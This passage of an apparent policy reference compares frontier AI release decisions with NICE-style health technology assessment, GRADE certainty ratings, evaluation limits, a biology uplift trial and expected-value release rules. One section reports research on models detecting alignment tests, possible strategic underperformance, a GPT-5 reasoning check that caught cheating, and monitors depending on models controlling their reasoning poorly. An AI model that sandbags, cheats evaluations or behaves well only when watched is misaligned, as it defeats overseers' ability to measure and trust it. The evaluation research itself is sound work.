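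Findings on how uncertainty affects recommendations are mixed. In a 2005 experiment, 37 current and former committee members chose between hypothetical treatments, and were 69% less likely to recommend one when its cost-effectiveness was very uncertain. Yet another study found considerable uncertainty about cost-effectiveness in 46% of real decisions up to the end of 2008, and committees recommended the treatment in 87% of those cases. The researchers suggested that committees may have managed the risk by limiting treatments to the patients for whom the evidence was strongest. Members may also have been stricter about hypothetical treatments than about real ones.

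Researchers who studied three appraisals from 2012 to 2014 found that committees also relied on "gut feeling" and a "fudge factor". One member said that when much remained unresolved, the committee became "more conservative in our estimate" of the ratio. This caution is understandable, but the committee may count the same doubt twice if it assumes a higher ratio and then requires a lower one because the ratio is uncertain.

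NICE recommends 91% of the medicines it evaluates, about 70 a year. That figure includes medicines whose makers cut the price after a negative draft, as the maker of the lung medicine did, and medicines that NICE recommends for only some of the patients the company had in mind, so it doesn't show how often the procedure changes the outcome. To measure the procedure's influence, researchers would have to compare final prices and restrictions with what companies first proposed.

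Most evidence on the evidence-to-decision framework comes from people who helped develop it. Neumann and colleagues tested successive versions in 15 guideline panels between 2012 and 2014, ten of them in Saudi Arabia. They asked for comments from the ten methodologists who had led the panels, all members of the GRADE working group. The methodologists thought the framework made a complex discussion simpler and more transparent.

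They also reported problems, which are more informative because of who reported them. Six panels had major difficulty with the questions about benefits and harms because members couldn't judge the size of an effect consistently. Three panels without health economists struggled to compare costs with benefits, and the only panel with health economists found the cost questions too superficial. Four methodologists complained that the form confused uncertainty about what patients value with variation in what they value. The working group revised the form in response. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether any panel would have made a different recommendation without the framework.

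Later research has not filled that gap. Meneses-Echavez, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Users' experiences with an interactive Evidence to Decision (iEtD) framework*, contacted 860 people who had registered for an online version of the framework. Only 81 replied. Of these, 20 had used it for real work or training, and eight agreed to an interview. Most of the eight liked it, although several preferred to fill in the form in Word. People who had given up on the tool were probably less likely to reply.

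*Evidence-to-Decision Frameworks* (Meneses-Echavez, Alonso-Coello and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared 66 guidelines from 17 countries and found that those using an evidence-to-decision framework scored higher on every part of two standard quality checklists. This is encouraging, but the frameworks may not have caused the higher scores, because organisations that adopt them may also have more money, better-trained staff and more time. The checklists also reward guideline writers for explaining how they got from evidence to recommendation, which the frameworks require, and a guideline can explain this well but still recommend the wrong treatment.

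## Fourth view: release decisions should be made as health technology decisions are

The first three views all leave someone to judge whether a risk is "sufficiently" minimised, whether an argument is strong, or what to do when estimates fall on both sides of a limit. People who hold the fourth view accept this and would regulate who makes the judgement and how.

Suppose Ruth and Tom had different jobs. Ruth works for the company and claims in its submission that the filters stop 90% of misuse attempts. Tom works for an independent group that repeats the tests with more patient attackers and finds that the filters stop 50%. A committee that includes neither of them hears both and rates the evidence on the filters as low certainty. It then works through a fixed list of questions, recommends that only vetted security firms get the model for now, and publishes its reasons. Ruth and Tom still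 disagree, but outsiders can see where, and the next company knows what evidence about filters the committee will want.

### A case assembled from parts

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to apply the whole HTA model to frontier AI releases. Work that covers both HTA and AI tends to address other questions. *Generative AI for Health Technology Assessment* (2024), for example, is about using AI to automate parts of HTA. The case for this view therefore has to draw on people who have argued for individual elements of the model, mostly without HTA in mind.

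Separating the roles has the most support. Barrett and colleagues want outside critics to attack a developer's safety case. A US executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for testing the cyber abilities of AI models, in which the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes something close to NICE's full arrangement. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the models, because they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still decide which models the government should examine before release, but developers would remain free to release them.

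On certainty, Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, propose that an organisation act only if its confidence in a decision exceeds a bar it set beforehand:

Conf(D | E) > τ(D)

D is the decision, E is the evidence, and τ is the threshold, which is higher when a mistake would be worse. Srivastava and Sah imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and both report 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, logged every case in which doctors overrode it, and kept records that outsiders could check. The other let doctors use it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Only the first hospital can defend a confident decision to use the system. They leave open the hard part, which is how to measure confidence.

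*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of AI companies. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the fourth they can rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two aren't yet feasible. The levels describe how much an auditor could check, so a release panel would still have to rate each finding separately, as GRADE panels do.

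A fixed list of questions also exists, but it is meant for grading a company's general policy. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) includes questions such as whether a framework has adequate safety margins and whether empirical evidence supports its reasoning. These are also good questions to ask about a release.

On publishing reasons, Ziosi and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice requires companies to explain in model reports why they are going ahead with deployment. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to have a standard structure that includes the auditors' reasoning. When OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model in September 2026, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that "we need a way to determine how these decisions were made" (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*).

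### Approval before sale

A better-known idea is to copy the bodies that license medicines. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, wants an approval system for AI like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026). *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a full scheme, based mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft designs:

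1. Before training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, the developer needs the regulator's permission. It must estimate how the model's abilities will develop and agree safety and security measures.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
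4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions for its release and the precautions that must continue afterwards.

*Certified Safe* describes how the FDA got its power over new drugs. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and smell. The medicine contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. AI Now Institute (2024) finds the phrase "FDA for AI" too crude, but adds that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until companies had to research them to sell them. This is a good argument for any compulsory review, including one modelled on HTA.

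An approval regulator would ask whether a model was safe enough to sell, whereas an HTA body would ask whether releasing it was better than the alternatives. The scheme in *Certified Safe* also needs a list of requirements complete enough to guarantee that a model is ready, and *Certified Safe* identifies writing such a list as one of five main challenges. A committee can work with an incomplete list because it can consider unexpected factors and explain how much weight it gave them.

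The HTA model is weak on enforcement. NICE has influence because the health service pays for medicines, but it can't stop a company from selling a rejected medicine privately. An AI panel would have no funding to withhold, so it would need either a regulator's legal power to block a release or a binding promise from developers to follow its recommendations.

Approval doesn't guarantee thorough testing either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, most AI-enabled medical devices go through a notification route, which generally requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. AI developers do something similar when they clear a new model by comparing it with an old one. The United States may not choose an approval system at all. In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to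 Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision.

### Where medicines and AI models differ

#### Safety comes first

A regulator has usually judged a medicine's safety before NICE appraises it, so a wrong recommendation mainly costs money that could have treated other patients. An AI panel would have no regulator checking safety first, and its mistakes could be much worse.

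Supporters can reply that the procedure works for safety questions too. The WHO panel on bedaquiline used an evidence-to-decision form to weigh extra deaths against extra cures, but it had trial data on both. A panel deciding on AI releases would need some minimum standard of safety that no amount of benefit could outweigh, and HTA doesn't supply one.

#### Few comparable products

NICE appraises dozens of medicines a year, often for diseases it has considered before, and QALYs let it compare a cancer drug with an asthma drug. An AI panel would review far fewer important models, and some would have abilities that no earlier model had.

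Testers can still compare models by giving them the same tasks, as the AI Security Institute did with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. HTA bodies also have to appraise the first medicine of a new kind. But an AI panel would lack data on outcomes, such as how many patients survived in a drug trial. A cyber range instead measures how many steps of a simulated attack a model completed. The panel could name the comparator in advance, as NICE does, but it would have no measure like the QALY for expressing the result.

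#### Products that change after the decision

Unlike a pill, an AI product can change after it is approved. *Frontier artificial intelligence and health technology assessment* (Hill, Pulsford and colleagues, 2026), a report for NICE's Decision Support Unit, examines how NICE should appraise general-purpose AI used in health care. One of its examples is an assistant built into electronic patient records. The supplier can update the model, rewrite its instructions, connect it to new data or change its safety controls, sometimes without a new version number. The product that doctors use can therefore differ from the one NICE assessed. Hill and colleagues call one result "evidence decay", meaning that good evidence stops applying because the product has changed.

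They discuss clinical tools rather than weapons or cyberattacks, but the same problem arises with dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic assessed its weapons risk in February 2026, it relied on filters that were off for millions of exchanges with contractors. Even a perfect test of those filters would not have described the product the contractors were using.

Hill and colleagues recommend that NICE:

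- tie its guidance to a particular version, configuration and use
- list in advance the changes that trigger a review, such as a new use, more autonomy or altered safeguards
- require a plan for how the supplier will test and announce changes
- allow conditional use of frequently updated products while evidence accumulates, with stated criteria for stopping.

Others are considering similar approaches. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. The FDA (2026) has asked for comments on how to monitor medical devices that use generative AI once they are on sale. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for this monitoring.

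Health bodies have an answer to the objection that drugs, unlike AI products, stay the same, but it is largely untried. Hill and colleagues admit that NICE used to promise reviews of its guidance after a set period but rarely carried them out because other work took priority. They rate version-bound guidance as only moderately feasible and formal change plans as a longer-term aim. They also warn that if the triggers are too strict, suppliers may avoid them by updating their products without disclosing it. An AI panel that attached conditions to a release would need dedicated staff to check them and the power to inspect the product in use.

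#### Deliberate misuse

Patients don't study drug trials to learn how to harm other people, but some people do misuse medicines such as opioids. Governments respond by restricting who can prescribe and buy them, much as AI developers limit access to vetted users. A drug's effect on the body stays the same however someone obtains it, but the share of attacks that a filter stops can fall the day after an appraisal if somebody publishes a new jailbreak. A panel would therefore have to treat any figure for how well safeguards work as temporary.

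Attackers would also read the panel's published reasons. NICE already discusses confidential prices in private, and Brundage and colleagues propose publishing redacted audit reports and giving the full versions to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. A similar approach seems workable here, although the public would have to trust that the redactions hid dangerous details and not weak reasoning.

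#### Months against weeks

In a NICE appraisal, the set periods for the company's submission and for comments can add up to 112 days, not counting time for analysis or meetings. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical.

Much of the work could start earlier, though. A panel could settle its questions, comparator and standards of evidence while the model was still in training, as the regulator does in *Certified Safe*. It could also skip models no more capable than ones it had already considered. Some waiting may be acceptable too. Under the June executive order, the government may ask participating developers for up to 30 days with a model before its first release to trusted partners. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum of 10 days, rising to perhaps 90, before a company can use a new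 model even internally for anything but safety testing. The waiting period would start when the company filed a fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. The fingerprint would also help with version control, although it wouldn't reveal changes to the filters or tools around the model.

A panel that decides within a month cannot wait for a long laboratory trial, so it would have to accept lower certainty ratings than a slower panel and would probably recommend narrower releases.

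#### Rare catastrophes

A trial with thousands of patients shows both a medicine's usual benefit and its more common harms, so NICE can reasonably work with averages. But suppose an AI panel can't tell whether a release adds a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. The expected deaths are 1,000 a year in the first case and 10 in the second. The chance of ten years passing without an attack is 99% at the higher risk (0.999¹⁰) and 99.99% at the lower, so the panel would learn almost nothing from ten such years about which risk is correct. For the same reason, it would be a mistake here to accept less certainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterwards, as the FDA may do.

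Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman making a similar point about the Challenger space shuttle. He argued that a known fault not having caused a disaster yet did not guarantee that the next flight would be safe. A panel could replace the average with a regulator's limit on each catastrophic risk, as Wasil and colleagues propose. Under GRADE, each such risk would get its own certainty rating, but it would nearly always be "very low".

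#### No recall

In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to find the poisonous medicine, and they recovered all 234 gallons that remained. Nobody could recover every copy of a model's weights after thousands of people had downloaded them or a thief had copied them.

A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own computers faster than any company can recall a drug, so it makes sense to release such a model conditionally while evidence comes in. Conditional release makes no sense for published weights, because a mistake would be permanent. A panel should therefore treat the publication of weights as a separate decision. For the same reason, publication would face a much higher bar under Srivastava and Sah's rule.

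### What survives the comparison

These elements of HTA carry over to AI release decisions:

- different people to produce the evidence, criticise it and decide
- a certainty rating for each important claim, made before the decision
- a fixed list of questions, with a comparator named in advance
- published reasons, without details that would help attackers
- conditional recommendations tied to one version and its safeguards, for hosted models only.

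These do not:

- QALYs, and any threshold based on average benefit
- NICE's timetable
- the assumption that a regulator has already dealt with safety
- reliance on later monitoring to reveal a mistake, where the harm is a rare catastrophe
- authority that comes from paying for the product.

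## How much evaluation results can show

The four views differ first on whether test results are good enough to base a decision on. Under the first view, they must be, because a judgement based mainly on scores determines which rule applies. If they aren't, a developer arguing a safety case can bring in other evidence, and an analyst estimating harm can widen the range of the estimate. A panel modelled on NICE would rate the evidence before relying on it.

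### How a score can mislead

Evaluators may fail to draw out a model's best performance. In April 2026, METR's *Notes*, a series of short research updates, described an experiment on how well four models could follow instructions about their own written reasoning. The average score was 2.9%, which rose to 8.8% after a small amount of extra training on different tasks. An evaluator who relied on the first score would have underestimated the ability by a factor of three. Someone who stole a model's weights could do the same training.

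Contamination has the opposite effect, because a model that saw the answers in training looks more capable than it is. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on known browser flaws.

A test can also become too easy. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR usually expresses ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. This estimate becomes very imprecise when a model can complete nearly all of a test's tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

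Some models notice when they are being tested. In November 2026, researchers writing in METR's notes had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the surroundings looked fake or the task looked like a trap. This mainly threatens the alignment tests, since a model might behave well only when it suspects one. To spoil a capability test, a model would have to underperform on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this on GPT-5, in which another AI reviewed the model's reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming strategically, though the review caught it cheating many times. The check depends on models being bad at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Their average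 score for such control is still low at 8.8%, but a little training was enough to raise it from 2.9%.

Outside evaluators also have little time. METR said it would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic to assess Mythos 5 more confidently. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for 10 business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Ten business days may be enough to run existing tests, but that leaves little time to build harder ones if the model passes them all.

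Even a well-run test may resemble real work only loosely. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messier ones. An attacker doesn't need tidy code, so the maintainers' complaints may matter less for cyberattacks. A difference that matters more is that test tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out. Suppose a model can complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack, but on a real network each step carries a 5% chance of alerting a defender who ends the attack. The model would complete the real attack only about 19% of the time (0.95³²).

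### Why finding nothing proves less

If a model breaks into a computer during a test, evaluators learn that it can break into that computer. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have used poor tools, run out of time or set a broken task.

Suppose Ruth and Tom think it equally likely that a new model can or can't take over a hospital network. If it can, their test has a 60% chance of revealing this. If it can't, there is still a 2% chance that the test wrongly suggests it can, perhaps because of contamination. The probability that the model has the ability is then:

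- after a success: (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 97%
- after a failure: (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98) ≈ 29%

A model that succeeds on the test almost certainly has the dangerous ability, but there is still almost a one in three chance that a model that fails is dangerous. Lowering that chance to 3% would require a test that reveals the ability 97% of the time when it is present.

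Repeating a test reduces uncertainty less than one might expect. If a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, someone who could try ten times would have a more than 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

This asymmetry makes the inability arguments under the second view hard to support, and it is a reason for OpenAI's practice of acting when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. But the asymmetry applies only to inferring capability from a score, not to inferring uplift.

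### A trial in a real laboratory

The best public evidence on uplift in biology comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

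Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. They were given no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

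The preregistered main outcome was completing the three middle tasks. Four people in the AI group completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is consistent with AI models cutting the success rate to about a quarter, raising it more than two and a half times, or anything in between.

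The trial was too small because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The secondary results favour the AI group somewhat:

- Its success rate was higher in four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The closest was growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3%. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions the gap was wider, 79.7% against 62.5%, and it was significant.
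- It succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.
- When the researchers divided four of the tasks into smaller steps, a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 steps.
- A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The most reasonable reading is that mid-2025 models probably helped novices a little, mostly in getting started.

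### Benchmarks, red teams and the trial

The same generation of models was outscoring experts on written biology tests, and some of the trial's results were consistent with those scores. Participants with AI got useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells and first requested DNA materials sooner. But they requested the correct materials no faster than the internet group, because the models often made up wrong sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching others.

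Expert red-teaming does not show how much a model would help a novice. A virologist testing a model knows which follow-up questions to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can't do either. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although heavier users did not do detectably better. They also note that earlier public studies, including a red-team exercise at RAND, mostly tested planning and finding information and involved no laboratory work.

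These results don't conflict, because the three methods measure different things. A written test measures a model's knowledge, red-teaming shows what an expert can get out of the model, and the trial shows what a beginner can do with it. A developer should therefore give red-teaming more weight than the trial if it is worried about a trained biologist with bad intentions, and less if it is worried about beginners. In the second case, it also shouldn't treat a high score on a virology test as a measure of uplift.

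### Rating the trial with GRADE

A panel deciding on a release in December 2026 would want to know how much *today's* models help a novice make a virus. As a randomised trial, this one starts at "high", and GRADE's five reasons for lowering the rating apply as follows:

| Reason | What bears on it | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Participants knew which group they were in, and the researchers lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial ended. But they did so before learning who was in which group, the staff who judged the samples didn't know either, and similar numbers dropped out of each group | None |
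| Inconsistency | Earlier laboratory studies were tiny or short, so there is little to compare. The results of the five tasks differ, but by no more than chance could explain | None |
| Indirectness | The models are more than a year old. The participants were students, the laboratory was already equipped, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project | Down two levels |
| Imprecision | Only nine people completed the main outcome, and the interval runs from a large reduction to a large increase | Down two levels |
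| Publication bias | The researchers registered the trial in advance and published a disappointing result. Nobody outside the companies knows what unpublished trials they have run | None, with some suspicion |

That is four levels down, and the scale has only three levels below "high", so the rating is "very low". A more lenient rater might lower it one level each for indirectness and imprecision, which would make it "low".

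One of the trial's three funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, and staff from several of those developers helped with the trial's design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and the blinding would have made it hard for anyone to bias the result. Selective publication is a greater worry. An advisory board had to approve publication and might have refused if AI had helped a great deal, so the missing results in this field could be the alarming ones, whereas in medicine they are usually the disappointing ones.

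The rating for imprecision depends on how large an effect the panel cares about. In the bioterrorism model described under the third view, Luca Righetti, who is also an author of this trial, assumed that AI enabled 10 more graduates in every 100 to make a virus. In the trial, the difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, which is entirely below 10. A panel that would act only on a ten-point rise could therefore call the trial precise enough. The table uses a stricter standard because the chance of success starts low, at 6.6%, and even a doubling to about 13% would matter.

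#### What the rating is good for

If the evidence were rated "very low", a developer could not cite this trial as proof that its new model is safe, nor could a critic cite the 1.42 as proof that it isn't. Listing the reasons for the rating separately can also help researchers decide what to do next. A larger trial would fix the imprecision. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. But a larger trial of the same models would not address their age, which is the more serious problem for anyone deciding on a release now.

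GRADE fits badly in other ways. Evidence about AI is nearly always indirect, because a new model has usually come out by the time researchers publish. Almost every human trial will therefore be rated "low" or "very low". Ratings that vary so little are of little help in choosing between two releases.

The rating also leaves out the likely direction of the error. Newer models probably help more than 2025 models did, so the trial is more likely to understate today's uplift than to overstate it. A panel should note this beside the rating, or readers may take "very low certainty" to mean "probably harmless".

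GRADE is also designed to rate estimates of an average effect, but in a release decision, one clear demonstration can matter more than any average. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a browser and produces a working attack, that single trial is enough to show that it can. GRADE doesn't easily accommodate this kind of evidence, so a panel should record demonstrated abilities separately and use the certainty rating only for claims about how much those abilities help people.

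### Abilities that are becoming harder to measure

In November 2026, METR reported that measurement is getting harder as models improve. Its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) had already described an enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. The November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer tasks and finds that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

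At that pace the tests become very expensive, because METR has to pay skilled people to do the tasks to find out how long they take. If three people each attempted 50 tasks that take 40 hours, that would take 6,000 hours, or roughly three years of work for one person. Long tasks are also less like tests, because a week's work usually involves asking colleagues and changing the plan, and there may be no answer for a computer to check.

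METR therefore included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may reassure anyone worried about AI systems taking over research, but they rest on human opinions of the work, which are slower to collect and easier to dispute than automatic scores.

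More access doesn't necessarily solve this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the published version had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### The defence of imperfect tests

Supporters of capability thresholds can accept most of this and still rely on tests, because a test with a consistent error can still show changes in capability. METR couldn't find an upper limit for Mythos 5, but could say that it generally did better than an early version of Mythos Preview and looked roughly in line with the trend.

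The trend seems more robust than the individual scores. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (November 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make a model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. At METR's current rate, a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months. A developer using the trend to plan safeguards a year ahead could allow for an error of that size, but a board deciding about a particular model this week could easily misjudge whether it is above or below a threshold. The reanalysis couldn't test whether the people who attempted the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that could change the doubling time itself.

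Conclusions drawn from the distance between two scores are less reliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

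The commentator Naam (2026) raises a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that the trend itself is misleading. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was growing. If dangerous work resembles ordinary office work, a warning based on benchmarks would come too early. An early warning is safer than a late one, but a company that prepares for several dangers that don't arrive may start to ignore the warnings.

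On this evidence, tests are good enough to help a developer decide when to start building safeguards and which models to examine closely. A high score can justify restricting a model until someone shows that the danger is small, but a low score alone is a poor reason to release a model more capable than any before it.

### What would settle the dispute

Both sides make testable predictions. For the model at the start of this reference, Ruth expected 2 extra successful attacks a year and Tom expected 40. Suppose their board writes down these forecasts before releasing the model. Even if investigators trace only one in four of the extra attacks to the model, they should find about ten in the first year if Tom is right, and probably none or one if Ruth is.

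The result of one such comparison would depend more on Ruth and Tom than on the tests. Researchers would need to repeat it across many models and check whether those with higher scores on cyber tests later had more confirmed misuse, after allowing for their safeguards and numbers of users. If they did, the scores would deserve a large part in release decisions, but not if misuse depended mostly on price or on how good the filters were. In August 2026, METR's staff tried something related by searching public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that AI had sped them up. But most of the data needed to study misuse is in the developers' own logs.

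Counting attacks won't work for biological weapons because attempts are too rare. The nearest substitute is to repeat laboratory trials and collect forecasts before each one. Before Hong and colleagues' trial, biologists and practised forecasters expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. They overestimated both the students' ability and how much the models would help. A new trial could keep the same tasks and add a third group using a current model. If benchmark gains carry over to the laboratory, that group should do clearly better than the one using 2025 models.

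## What to decide when the evidence does not settle the question

The four views also differ on whether critics have to prove that a model is dangerous or the developer has to prove that it is safe. Tests often leave this unclear, and the developer can then release the model in the meantime under the first rule but has to hold it back under the second.

Depending on its wording, a threshold policy can place the burden of proof on those who say a model is safe or on those who say it is dangerous. OpenAI took on the burden itself when it treated Astra as Critical because it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. A developer who must argue a safety case always carries the burden, while an analyst who compares estimated harm with a limit can shift it by choosing the high or low end of the estimate. A NICE committee can also allow limited use while the company collects the missing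 evidence.

### A rule for releasing under doubt

Suppose that releasing a safe model brings a benefit B, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss L, and withholding the model brings 0. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected value of releasing it is:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

Release beats withholding only if this is above zero, which means:

p < B / (B + L)

Ruth and Tom's board thinks that releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much harm as releasing a safe one would do good (B = 1, L = 99). The limit on the probability that the model is dangerous is therefore 1%, so the developer has to provide strong evidence of safety. If L were equal to B, the limit would be 50%, and critics would have to show that the model was more likely dangerous than not. People who disagree about the burden of proof therefore often disagree about how bad a mistake would be.

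Before any testing, the board puts the chance that its new model is dangerous at 5%. That is above 1%, so without more evidence it should withhold the model. It then runs a test that catches 90% of dangerous models and passes 80% of safe ones. Of 1,000 models like this one, 50 would be dangerous and 950 safe. The test would pass 5 of the dangerous ones and 760 of the safe ones, so the chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is:

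5 / (5 + 760) ≈ 0.65%

This is below the limit, and the board should release the model. But if the test catches only 70% of dangerous models, 15 of them pass:

15 / (15 + 760) ≈ 1.9%

The board should now withhold the model, even though it passed. A pass justifies release here only if the test catches at least about 85% of dangerous models. If a system card reports a pass but doesn't estimate what share of dangerous models the test would miss, it leaves out the number the decision depends on.

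### What further evidence is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by deciding after learning something instead of before. Without a test, Ruth and Tom's board withholds the model and gets 0. With the better test, it would release 765 models in every 1,000. Of these, 760 would bring a benefit of 1 and five would cause a loss of 99:

(760 − 5 × 99) / 1,000 = 0.265

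The test is therefore worth about a quarter of the benefit of a safe release. If that benefit is $100 million, the board should pay up to $26.5 million for the test, including any losses from waiting for the result. A perfect test would be worth $95 million.

The weaker test has no value by itself, because the board would withhold the model whatever the result. It could still be useful alongside a different test of the same quality, built by another team. If the two tests made their mistakes independently, a model that passed both would have about a 0.73% chance of being dangerous, which is low enough to release it. If both tests missed the same dangerous models, the second pass would add nothing. If the second test took so long that half the benefit of release disappeared while the possible loss stayed the same, the highest acceptable chance would fall to about 0.5%, and two passes would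 no longer be enough.

NICE's committee members sometimes reason this way without doing the calculation. *Still elegantly muddling through?* (Calnan, Hashem and Brown) describes a drug appraisal in which one member said the committee could "get away with a lot of uncertainty" when a drug's cost was far from the threshold, and implied that it couldn't when the cost was close. Another member was horrified at having to predict effects over 32 months from 16 weeks of data. More data would have been valuable in that appraisal because the drug's cost was near the threshold.

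The weakness of these calculations is that the board guessed most of the inputs. Suppose Ruth accepts the starting figure of 5% but Tom thinks 10% is more realistic. After a pass on the better test, Tom's estimate is 1.4%, so he would withhold a model that Ruth would release. The decision changes at a starting figure of about 7.5%, and nobody can estimate an untested model's chance of being dangerous that precisely. Ruth would also withhold the model if she thought a dangerous release was more than 152 times as bad as a safe one is good, instead of 99 times.

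For the worst catastrophes, the rule requires more than any test can provide. If L were a million, the test could miss no more than about 1.5 in every 100,000 dangerous models. Nobody could confirm that a test was this reliable, because there are far too few models to try it on. A board facing such a loss has to rely on safeguards or a narrower release.

A good intermediate option makes general release harder to justify. Suppose that offering the model only to vetted security firms would bring 30% of the benefit and 2% of the possible loss. This restricted release is justified if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 13%, so the board could start with it before running any test. But general release now has to be better than both restricted release and withholding the model, which requires the chance of danger to be below about 0.7%.

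### How Anthropic has acted under doubt

#### Stronger safeguards as a precaution

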